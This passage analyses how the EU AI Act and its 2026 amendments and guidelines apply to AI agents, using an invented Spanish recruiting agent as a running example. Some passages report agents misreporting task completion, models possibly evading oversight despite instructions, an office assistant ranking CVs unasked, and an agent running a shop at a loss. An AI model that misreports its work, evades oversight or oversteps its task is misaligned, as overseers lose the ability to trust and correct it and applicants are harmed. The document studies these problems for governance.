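The European Commission takes the most favourable view of how well the existing rules fit agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and an interface, which makes the whole product an AI system, so the rules for models and systems apply to it. A practical advantage of this approach is that the law does not have to define "agent", a word the Commission notes people use inconsistently. A separate legal category would need a boundary that vendors could design around, whereas under the present definitions the recruiting vendor gains nothing by calling its product an assistant.

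The Commission also points to rules that don't depend on a high-risk use. It considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and says compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can also be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, the Act's label for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The definitions determine only whether the Act applies. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

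Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents, but they argue that if a provider can't trace how a high-risk agent's behaviour changes after the sale, it can't show that the agent meets the Act's requirements and so can't lawfully sell it in the EU. They advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the recruiting agent, the people affected would include the hiring manager who receives its emails as well as the applicants.

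In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among well-defined roles. These assumptions hold reasonably well for a credit-scoring model, but an agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions, which can change at any time.

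One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop in 2025. It found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. The results were much better when Anthropic repeated the experiment in its offices with newer models and better oversight tools, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the legal point holds however good they are. The Act requires "accuracy", which only makes sense if there is a correct answer, and often there is none when deciding which of two qualified applicants should rank higher.

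The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had raised similar concerns in a June 2025 report. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the European standards then being drafted "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This criticism is narrower than the one in *Regulating AI Agents*, because a committee can revise a standard without new legislation. The speaker in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, said that duties exist all along the supply chain but that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, so the report and the later article are not independent. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, also found potential gaps in EU rules and called for continuous oversight, according to ACM's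 *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

### Following and stopping 4,800 actions

Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor, override and stop the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes people can follow the agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. An automatic emergency stop works only for events that its designers specified in advance. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which no longer exists once an applicant has received a rejection email.

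Approving every action would take a recruiter 40 hours per vacancy. Reviewing only the 400 candidate decisions, at three minutes each, would take 20 hours. This is quicker because the recruiter mostly ignores the steps behind each decision. Checking all 12 tool calls for an applicant in three minutes would allow 15 seconds per call and leave no time to read the CV. A recruiter could approve applicant 212's score of 54 without noticing that the agent had searched for an earlier application.

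Research on human review makes even the 20 hours look optimistic. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a substantial body of research showing that effective oversight is hard even when a system presents clear decisions one at a time. Attention drifts during monitoring, and people get used to anomalies. The paper also cites work by Faas and colleagues on how a human reviewer can make a decision look legitimate without really controlling it. These findings don't give an error rate for recruiters, but they are a good reason to doubt that the 390th application would get the same attention as the tenth.

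The agent's own report may also mislead the reviewer. Nannini and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If the recruiting agent skips some certificates but reports that it checked them all, a recruiter who reads only that report cannot detect the error.

Article 14 arguably requires less than its critics suggest. Oversight measures must be appropriate and proportionate, and Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not require a person to intervene before every decision. Whether intervention is needed depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. An irreversible action may need approval beforehand, while a calendar check can go ahead without it. A hiring agent could also assess the next applicant while a recruiter considers the previous one. This makes the law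 workable, but if the agent proposes 300 rejections and each takes three minutes to confirm, the recruiter still needs 15 hours.

### Oversight before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose moving part of the work to an earlier stage. Before the agent starts, the person responsible sets out the rules, constraints and values it must work within, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. The agent then plans its own steps inside those limits. Afterwards, the person inspects what it did and revises the limits for the next run. For the recruiting agent, an invented set might include these:

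- Search for earlier applications for every applicant or for none.
- Never open medical certificates.
- Treat a career break as neutral.
- Send a recruiter any score within five points of the cut-off, and any CV that the agent can't read.

Suppose these conditions send 60 of the 400 applications to a recruiter, who spends five minutes on each. The recruiter also picks 20 of the other 340 at random and spends ten minutes checking every step the agent took.

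| Arrangement | Recruiter's time per vacancy | What could go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 40 hours | Patterns that appear only across many applicants |
| Review every candidate decision | 20 hours | Improper steps behind a plausible score |
| Set limits, then review 60 referred cases and 20 others | 8 hours 20 minutes, plus time to write the limits | Problems that nobody anticipated and the sample misses |

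The sample is a weak safeguard against rare errors. If the agent mishandles three of the 340 applicants it doesn't refer, a random check of 20 has an 83% chance of missing all three. The sample is much better at finding a systematic fault, such as a search the agent runs for only half the applicants.

Limits set in advance can't fully replace a person's decision in this case. Data protection law restricts decisions with significant effects that software makes alone, so the Spanish employer would still need a recruiter to be meaningfully involved in most rejections. Nannini and colleagues summarise guidance on agents that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published in February 2026. The guidance advises against letting an agent combine three things without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. The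 recruiting agent could do all three, because it reads files from strangers, may see their medical details and sends them rejections. Baum and colleagues accept that both advance limits and human decisions are necessary, since their limits include conditions for calling in a human.

The limits may also have no effect in practice. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a written policy and a schedule of inspections can create an illusion of control. Nannini and colleagues also warn that training may have rewarded a model for evading oversight, and that the model might then do so even when its instructions forbid it. They conclude that some limits must be enforced outside the model, for example by giving the agent no way to open medical certificates.

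#### Who has to set the limits

Article 14 is addressed to the vendor, but the employer knows its own vacancies and would have to set many of the limits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves a serious gap, because the vendor must design and explain oversight measures but the Act doesn't clearly require the employer to put complex ones into practice. Article 26 does require deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, and Baum and colleagues think this could include setting the limits.

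The generous reading seems better where the instructions are specific. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, an employer that turns confirmation off is not following them. If the vendor writes only that "appropriate oversight is recommended", an authority would have much less to enforce. The quality of the employer's oversight therefore depends partly on how precise the instructions are.

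Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether an employer that deploys an agent and writes detailed limits for it could count as substantially modifying it, and so become its provider under Article 25. If so, the most careful employers would, perversely, take on the heaviest duties. The vendor can reduce this risk by including a range of customer-set limits in its original conformity assessment, so that choosing among them is a planned change.

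Baum and colleagues don't present their proposal as ready for use. An agent would need to incorporate the reasons behind its limits, leave a record that people can check against those reasons, and let people revise them one at a time. Evidence from deployed agents suggests that current systems meet these conditions only weakly, if at all. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively without meeting these conditions, organisations should postpone using them. Their account of responsibility also assumes a single person in charge, so applying it to an employer with a team of recruiters would take further work.

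### When a changing agent becomes a new product

A substantial modification makes the agent a new system in law, which requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if it was unforeseen and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This test is easy to apply to a software update with a date and a version number, but harder to apply to an agent whose behavior changes over several months without anyone installing an update.

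Nannini and colleagues divide such changes into three kinds, and the recruiting agent could undergo any of them.

The agent searches for an earlier application from applicant 212 but not from applicant 211. Choosing from a documented set of tools is normal behaviour for an agent. If the vendor described these searches in the technical file, tested them and assessed their risks, they are a foreseen adaptation, not a modification. The difference in treatment may still be unfair, but that falls under the rules on risk and bias.

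The vendor retrains the scoring component each month on decisions that recruiters have confirmed. Under Article 43(4), changes do not count as substantial modifications, which require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. The vendor could, for example, commit to monthly retraining in which the gap between men's and women's pass rates never moves by more than two percentage points. If the gap moves by six points, the change is outside the plan and probably affects compliance, so the vendor may need a new assessment. These figures are invented, and the Act leaves providers to set their own.

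**Unforeseen drift.** The agent keeps notes from one vacancy to the next. After several months, the notes include a remark that recruiters tend to reject people with career breaks, and the agent starts to give those people lower scores. Nobody retrained a model or edited an instruction, and the agent did not change on any particular day.

The legal concept of substantial modification fits this last case badly. It draws on the EU's Blue Guide on product rules, which has a three-part test for software. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, it must introduce a new hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then supply the modified product or put it into service. An agent that drifts on the employer's account may meet the first two conditions, but nobody supplies it or puts it into service again. Nannini and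 colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

However, the vendor has duties whatever the drift is called. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the agent's life, and Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor the agent after the sale. If monitoring shows that people with career breaks have started to fail more often, the vendor has to deal with it. The label mainly determines whether a new conformity assessment is due and whether another firm has become the provider.

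The conclusion about unlawful agents depends on the drift being untraceable, because a vendor that can detect drift can correct it. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and investigating when the difference passes a threshold. The vendor would need saved versions of the agent's notes to tell drift from ordinary random variation. It could also use them to find the week in which the remark about career breaks appeared, delete the remark and rerun the affected applications. A vendor could also avoid this source of drift by having the agent start each vacancy with no notes.

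Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but the July amendments postponed them for recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. An untraceable recruiting agent is therefore not yet unlawful on this ground. They also say that validated methods for evaluating this kind of drift hardly exist for multi-agent systems, so the extra time may be needed.

Data protection law makes the saved versions harder to keep. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AEPD wants an agent's memory separated by user and purpose, with strict retention periods and a way to erase personal data. Separate memories would limit drift from one vacancy to another, but erasure could remove the evidence of how the drift happened. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a paradox of traceability and suggests layered records, with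 access that depends on a person's role. The vendor could keep the agent's general notes for years and its notes on named applicants for much less time.

#### Changes that people make deliberately

Even ordinary changes can be hard to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer that bought a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are less clear:

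- using the tool for every job the company advertises;
- retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications;
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off in the vendor's own settings;
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which the vendor does remotely.

The settings example seems the easiest to resolve. A vendor that offers an adjustable cut-off has foreseen that customers will adjust it, but may have tested only cut-offs between 50 and 70. If the vendor states that range in the instructions, an employer can rely on the original assessment when it chooses 55, but not when it finds a way to set the cut-off at 20.

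Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. If the recruiting vendor plans for many tools, job types and model versions, fewer later changes will count as unforeseen. A broad plan should also cost more, because the vendor has to assess and test everything in it. The danger is that a vendor writes a plan broad enough to cover almost any change but supports it with only a few tests. No outside body would catch this before a recruitment agent is sold.

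### Four firms behind one rejection

At least four firms can affect applicant 212's result. The model developer controls how the model responds, the vendor controls the agent's instructions and tools, a tool supplier controls what a qualifications check returns, and the employer controls the job description and the recruiters. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it.

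Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They say an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. In the recruiting case, these may be spread across different firms. The recruiter has authority over the rejection, but only the vendor can change the agent's instructions, and the tool supplier may hold the log that explains the error.

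Article 25 and the contracts under it deal with some failures much better than others. The cases below are invented.

| Failure | Who controls the cause | Does the Act or a contract settle who must act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's standing instructions penalise career breaks | Vendor | Yes: the vendor is the provider |
| A manager tells a general office assistant to rank CVs | Employer | Yes: the employer becomes the provider |
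| A model update shifts every score | Model developer | Partly: the vendor answers for the agent, but its written agreement determines what notice and help it gets |
| A qualifications service reports a valid diploma as invalid | Tool supplier | Partly: the vendor answers for the agent, and the supplier owes it information and help under a written agreement |
| An assistant told to "deal with the inbox" starts ranking applicants | Nobody chose this use | Unclear |
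| Several agents produce an unfair result although each follows its own rules | No single firm | No |

For the first two failures, the Act works as intended. An authority can identify the provider and demand the technical file.

A contract could help the vendor deal with problems like the model update and the faulty diploma check. It could give the vendor 30 days' notice of updates, the right to keep using the old version during tests, and access to the supplier's logs within five days of a complaint. These terms would help the vendor find the cause of a failure and recover its losses. The vendor would keep its duties under the Act, so a Spanish authority could still order it to correct the agent. The contract would also give applicant 212 no direct claim against the supplier.

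Gardhouse and colleagues argue that tool suppliers fall outside the Act's core categories, so their governance is very limited. This is largely right, although Article 25 requires written agreements with most suppliers of tools for high-risk systems. The supplier has to help the vendor comply but doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements itself. If the same diploma service supplied an agent with no high-risk use, Article 25 would not require an agreement.

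The vendor may also know too little about the model to judge its risks. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a model developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools. Better disclosure would help, but the vendor would therefore still have to test the finished agent.

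#### A purpose that nobody chose

The following example shows a weakness in the idea of intended purpose. Suppose an employee asks a general assistant to deal with a shared inbox, and the assistant finds 60 job applications, ranks them and forwards the best ten, although the employee never asked for a ranking. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited here because it depends on someone having modified the system's purpose, while the effective purpose came from the system's own behaviour.

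The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly answer this question. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials otherwise show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft applies the same approach to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This would put pressure on the assistant's provider to block CV ranking or prepare for it. The approach would help less where the provider has properly excluded recruitment and the assistant ranks CVs anyway.

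A low threshold for becoming a provider would create problems too. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare degrees. If each such use made the employer a provider, thousands of ordinary employers could take on a provider's full duties.

#### Failures between systems

The hardest cases arise when every system works as its provider planned. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The update may not be a substantial modification of either system, yet patients could face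 a higher risk.

Something similar could happen in recruitment. Suppose applicants use their own agents, which submit revised CVs until the recruiting agent responds favourably. Applicants with persistent software would gradually rank higher, even if no agent broke a rule. The recruiting vendor has some responsibility, because Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. But the vendor can't see how the applicants' agents work, and it has no contract with their makers.

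The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models recognises that agents can cause harm through their interactions. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce these risks or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

Baum and colleagues respond to the many-hands problem by arguing that moral responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it, so an agent's user and its provider can each owe a full explanation for the same harm. This is a good answer to firms that blame one another after an applicant complains. It doesn't settle who pays compensation, and the paper leaves interactions among several agents for later work.

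Part of this reasoning already applies to the employer under data protection law. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AEPD holds that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it processes personal data remains legally responsible despite the agent's autonomy. The Spanish employer would normally be that organisation, so it could not answer a data protection complaint by blaming the agent or its vendor.

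Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act, to detect harms that no single firm can see. If 40 employers reported the same odd pattern in their rankings, the central body might recognise a problem that each employer had taken for chance. It would still need a legal basis for deciding which of the firms involved must fix the problem.

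## The 2026 amendments to the AI Act and the Commission's guidance on agents

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to move deadlines and cut paperwork. The amendments leave open most of the questions critics had raised about drifting behaviour and shared responsibility. The European Commission has addressed agents separately in two sets of non-binding guidelines, a draft on which systems are high-risk and a final text on what AI systems must disclose to people.

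### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The high-risk duties for systems such as the recruiting agent were due to start on 2 August 2026, so Parliament and Council had less than nine months to agree on a postponement. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A deal was due in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over AI in products already covered by EU safety laws delayed it.

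The negotiators had a provisional agreement by 13 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline, so a recruiting vendor that stopped preparing when it read the proposal took a considerable risk.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
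| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the duty is weaker |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency towards people (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time to mark generated content |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

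The European Union postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the test for high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. For the recruiting agent, the postponement covers almost everything, including the risk file, the event log and the employer's notice to applicants.

The duty to report serious incidents and applicant 212's right to an explanation are in other chapters, and the amendments do not postpone them. Both have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply to recruitment until December 2027. The two provisions therefore probably have no effect on the recruiting agent before then, though the legislators could have made this clearer.

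The amendments also give the AI Office exclusive authority over a system if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model it is built on, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. A model developer that sold its own recruiting agent would therefore deal with the AI Office. The vendor in this example uses another firm's model, so it stays under the national authorities, as does the Spanish employer.

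### Agents already on the market

An agent can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if the vendor first sells that type and model in the EU before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027 can sell the same version to 200 more employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. If one of those employers rejects a job applicant in 2030, the AI Act might never have required anyone to keep a log.

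This exemption suits a machine that leaves the factory in its final form. A vendor that replaces its agent's model twice a year will probably lose the exemption quickly, but the amendments don't specify whether a new model, an extra tool or rewritten standing instructions counts as a significant change in design. A new model that changes every test score probably counts, while correcting a spelling mistake clearly doesn't. For changes between these extremes, the rule gives vendors a reason to delay improvements, including safety improvements, that might end their exemption.

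Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A Spanish town hall would have to make an old recruiting agent comply by then, while a private employer might never have to.

### Literacy, registration and tests for bias

The 2024 text required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended Article 4, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Spanish employer could probably comply by giving its recruiters a short course on how the agent scores CVs, even if one of them learned little from it.

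The EU says it weakened the literacy rule because a strict duty didn't suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones most. Even so, from December 2027, Article 26 will require the people who oversee the recruiting agent to have the necessary competence and training. The weaker rule therefore matters more for systems outside the high-risk category, such as the invoice agent.

The amendments also simplified registration. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. An employer can look up which exemption the vendor relied on, but only an authority can demand the reasoning.

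The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. EU data law gives information about health or ethnicity some of its strongest protection, and the 2024 text let only providers of high-risk systems use it, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. A firm may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The Spanish employer could use this permission to check whether the agent gives disabled applicants lower scores, but the new article does not require it to.

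### The arguments over the delay

The EU justified the postponement mainly by the lack of technical standards, official guidance and, in some countries, national authorities. For example, the law required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but even the draft did not appear until 19 May. Under the original timetable, the vendor would have had 75 days to read the draft, classify its agent and comply, with most of the standards unfinished. A small firm might have built a logging system in July and rebuilt it a year later to match the standard.

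The argument against delay is that people bear the risks in the meantime. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) completed its research on high-risk AI before the Commission proposed the amendments, and its report does not assess them. But its director, Sirpa Rautio, commented on simplification in general: "Simplifying regulation is welcome, but not at the expense of fundamental rights". An employer that filled five vacancies a month with the recruiting agent would process 32,000 applications during the 16 months of delay. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect those applicants, but without logs they would find it harder to prove a breach.

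The case for delay is convincing for the technical requirements but much weaker for duties that need no standard, such as naming a trained recruiter to oversee the agent or telling applicants that an AI system is involved. The EU could have let those duties start in August 2026 and postponed the rest.

The new dates are also fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after they are sold. If it publishes on that date, the vendor will have three months to apply the guidance.

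### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how providers should classify their own products. An authority can later disagree with a provider's classification, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission would treat a general office assistant that reads files and sends email as high-risk if its materials, including contracts and the usage policy, present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

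If the terms of service forbid using the assistant for recruitment, but a sales video shows a manager asking it to find the five best CVs in a folder, the exclusion would fail. The provider would have to withdraw the video and state the limit clearly in all its materials. Making the assistant refuse such requests would also be wise, although the draft does not expressly require it.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds that the draft's general principles significantly broaden the high-risk rules in some cases. The Commission comes close to treating a foreseeable use as an intended one whenever the provider fails to exclude it. A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. The Commission's approach is easy to defend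 when the sales material invites the use, but harder when the provider never mentioned recruitment.

#### Agents made of several parts

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission treats several AI systems, including agents that work together, as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

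The draft's examples include a tool that compares a candidate's professional accreditation with an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". This tool is exempt on its own, but it becomes part of a high-risk system if the recruiting agent calls it and lowers the candidate's score because of the answer. The same would apply to the agent that checks applicants' foreign diplomas.

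The recruitment entry does not cover software that applicants use themselves. The Commission gives the example of a tool that tailors a candidate's CV to a vacancy and is controlled by the candidate rather than the employer. If applicants' agents keep revising CVs until the recruiting agent responds favourably, only the recruiting agent has to meet the high-risk requirements.

### An agent that only books interviews

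Suppose the vendor also sells a separate agent that only books interviews. The Commission places such a system within Annex III's recruitment entry, so the vendor needs an exemption under Article 6(3). Meeting one of four conditions is enough.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Does the booking agent meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Yes. It matches calendars, proposes times and sends reminders |
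| It improves the result of a completed human activity | No. Booking a meeting does not refine the recruiter's choice of candidates |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them | No. This condition is for tools that check completed human assessments |
| It prepares for a later assessment | Possibly, since the booking comes before the interview, but the vendor doesn't need this condition |

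The draft accepts a nearly identical example as a narrow procedural task. The system in that example can even record requests for a sign-language interpreter or a longer interview.

The vendor loses the exemption if its agent profiles people. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability, health or behaviour. The booking agent handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone when it arranges a time. If it reported that a candidate had taken three days to reply and seemed uninterested, it would be profiling. The full recruiting agent cannot use the exemption. The draft's high-risk examples include a background-check system that flags unexplained employment gaps, much as the recruiting agent did with applicant 212.

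Requiring human review does not exempt a system either. The Commission accepts human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of human work.

The draft is less clear about a booking agent that works with other agents. Paragraph 90 denies the exemption to a system that is part of complex interconnected systems, "such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude even a harmless calendar tool. Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. The test in paragraph 76 is more sensible and would probably produce the following results.

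| Version of the booking agent | Likely classification |
| --- | --- |
| Books times for candidates whom a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Reserves the last free slots for the candidates with the highest scores | High-risk, because the scores now affect who gets an interview |
| Reports slow replies as a sign of low interest | High-risk, because it profiles candidates |
| Invites the ranking agent's top ten without waiting for a recruiter | High-risk, as part of a combined system |
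| Comes from one vendor, and the employer connects it to another vendor's ranking agent | Probably high-risk if the two act together, but it is unclear who provides the combination |

In the last case, the employer might become the provider under Article 25.

The safest design gives the booking agent access to calendars and contact details but not to CVs or scores. A marketing claim that an agent "only books interviews" is much less convincing if the agent can open every application.

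The vendor must also write down its assessment before the sale. For the booking agent, a page might be enough to describe the agent's purpose and explain why recruitment is an Annex III use and why booking is a narrow procedural task that involves no profiling. The vendor then registers the agent and keeps the page ready for the authority. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can order corrections and fine the provider.

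The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the text was still a draft in early September. In May the Commission was also preparing guidelines on Article 25 and on the duties for high-risk systems. A vendor should check for final versions before relying on any of the classifications above.

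### What an agent has to disclose

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its first paragraph requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things.

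Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) mentions only the artificial nature of the system. The Commission bases the addition on the need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. A provider could challenge the addition in court but would have little reason to, since compliance takes one more line of text.

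The duty also covers agents that share a task. If the recruiting agent uses a calendar agent to contact a candidate, the candidate should still learn that the message comes from an AI system acting for the Spanish employer.

An agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. This includes steps where it relies on another AI system's output. Before a recruiter confirms the rejection of an applicant with a foreign diploma, the screen might read: "Another AI system reported this diploma as invalid. No person has checked the result." The recruiter then knows what to check. The notice helps an investigator only if the vendor also logs it, which Article 50 doesn't require.

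Providers need not tell people what is already obvious, and the Commission's examples include an internal HR assistant for trained staff. This may not excuse the vendor from all notices to its recruiters, because a recruiter can know that the ranking agent is AI without knowing that a second system judged the diploma. The exception will rarely apply to candidates, because the Commission limits it to cases where almost no doubt remains.

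#### Unpredictable contact and calls between machines

A provider can't always predict whether a person will read an agent's message. An agent that asks a former employer for a reference, for example, might get a reply from a manager or from another agent. In such cases the provider should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be in contact with a person.

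Calls between machines need no notice if nobody is meant to see the output. In the hypothetical breakdown of the recruiting agent's work, only the request for a recruiter's confirmation and the message to the candidate reach a person. These are two of the 12 tool calls per applicant, or 800 of the 4,800 calls for a whole vacancy.

The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, so a rejection email from an address that accepts no replies may fall outside Article 50(1). An invitation that asks for a reply is clearly covered. The duty does not apply to messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the candidate's main contact, but a recruiter who approves 300 messages in ten minutes has barely reviewed them. Labelling every message is easier than deciding which ones need a label.

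#### Proof of who sent the agent

The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, because anyone, including a fraudster, can claim in an email to act for a company. It mentions electronic attestations (digitally certified statements) held in the EU Digital Identity Wallet or the proposed European Business Wallet.

For example, the Spanish employer could give its agent an attestation that the agent may book interviews for the company until 31 March. The candidate's software could check the attestation before the candidate replied. The guidelines present such credentials as optional, so a plain written notice is still enough.

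### A notice for a candidate

The recruiting agent could send this invitation to a successful applicant. The company and the recruiter are invented.

> **This message comes from an AI system, not a person.** The system is acting for Ejemplo Logística, S.A., which received your application for warehouse manager and would like to interview you. If you reply with a time that suits you, the AI system will book it. You can also ask for an interpreter, extra time or a different format. The AI system also read and scored your application. A recruiter, Marta Ruiz, reviewed it and chose the candidates for interview. If you would rather deal with a person, you can reply PERSON.

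The opening paragraph covers both disclosures in the guidelines. The third paragraph covers in advance the employer's separate duty, which starts in December 2027, to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. The Commission allows firms to combine the two notices. Offering a human contact is good practice, but Article 50 does not require it.

Under the Commission's guidance, the greeting "Hello, I'm Sofía, your recruitment assistant" would not be enough to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI, because a person could have written it. The Commission also rejects disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, a general statement that a website uses AI, and a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs".

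One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The agent must also answer truthfully if the candidate asks whether it is a person. Reminders may be necessary in riskier settings, or where people need them to stay aware of, and in control of, an agent's actions.

### Marking what the agent writes

Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The hidden mark does not replace the visible notice, because a candidate reading an email can't see the mark.

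The guidelines cover agents whose actions produce content that people will perceive. Applied to the recruiting agent, they give roughly these results:

| Output | Does the vendor have to mark it? |
| --- | --- |
| An email that the model writes to a candidate | Yes |
| A summary of a CV for the recruiter | Probably |
| A score of 54 | No, because it is only a short sequence of numbers |
| A calendar request to another program | No |
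| The model's intermediate reasoning | No |
| A rejection copied unchanged from the employer's template | Probably not, because the agent generated nothing |

The vendor may use a marking method built into the underlying model but remains responsible for showing that the method complies. The duty extends only as far as is technically feasible, which matters for email because a 60-word message leaves little room for a watermark in the choice of words, and a mark in the file's metadata is lost when someone copies the text.

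### The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment

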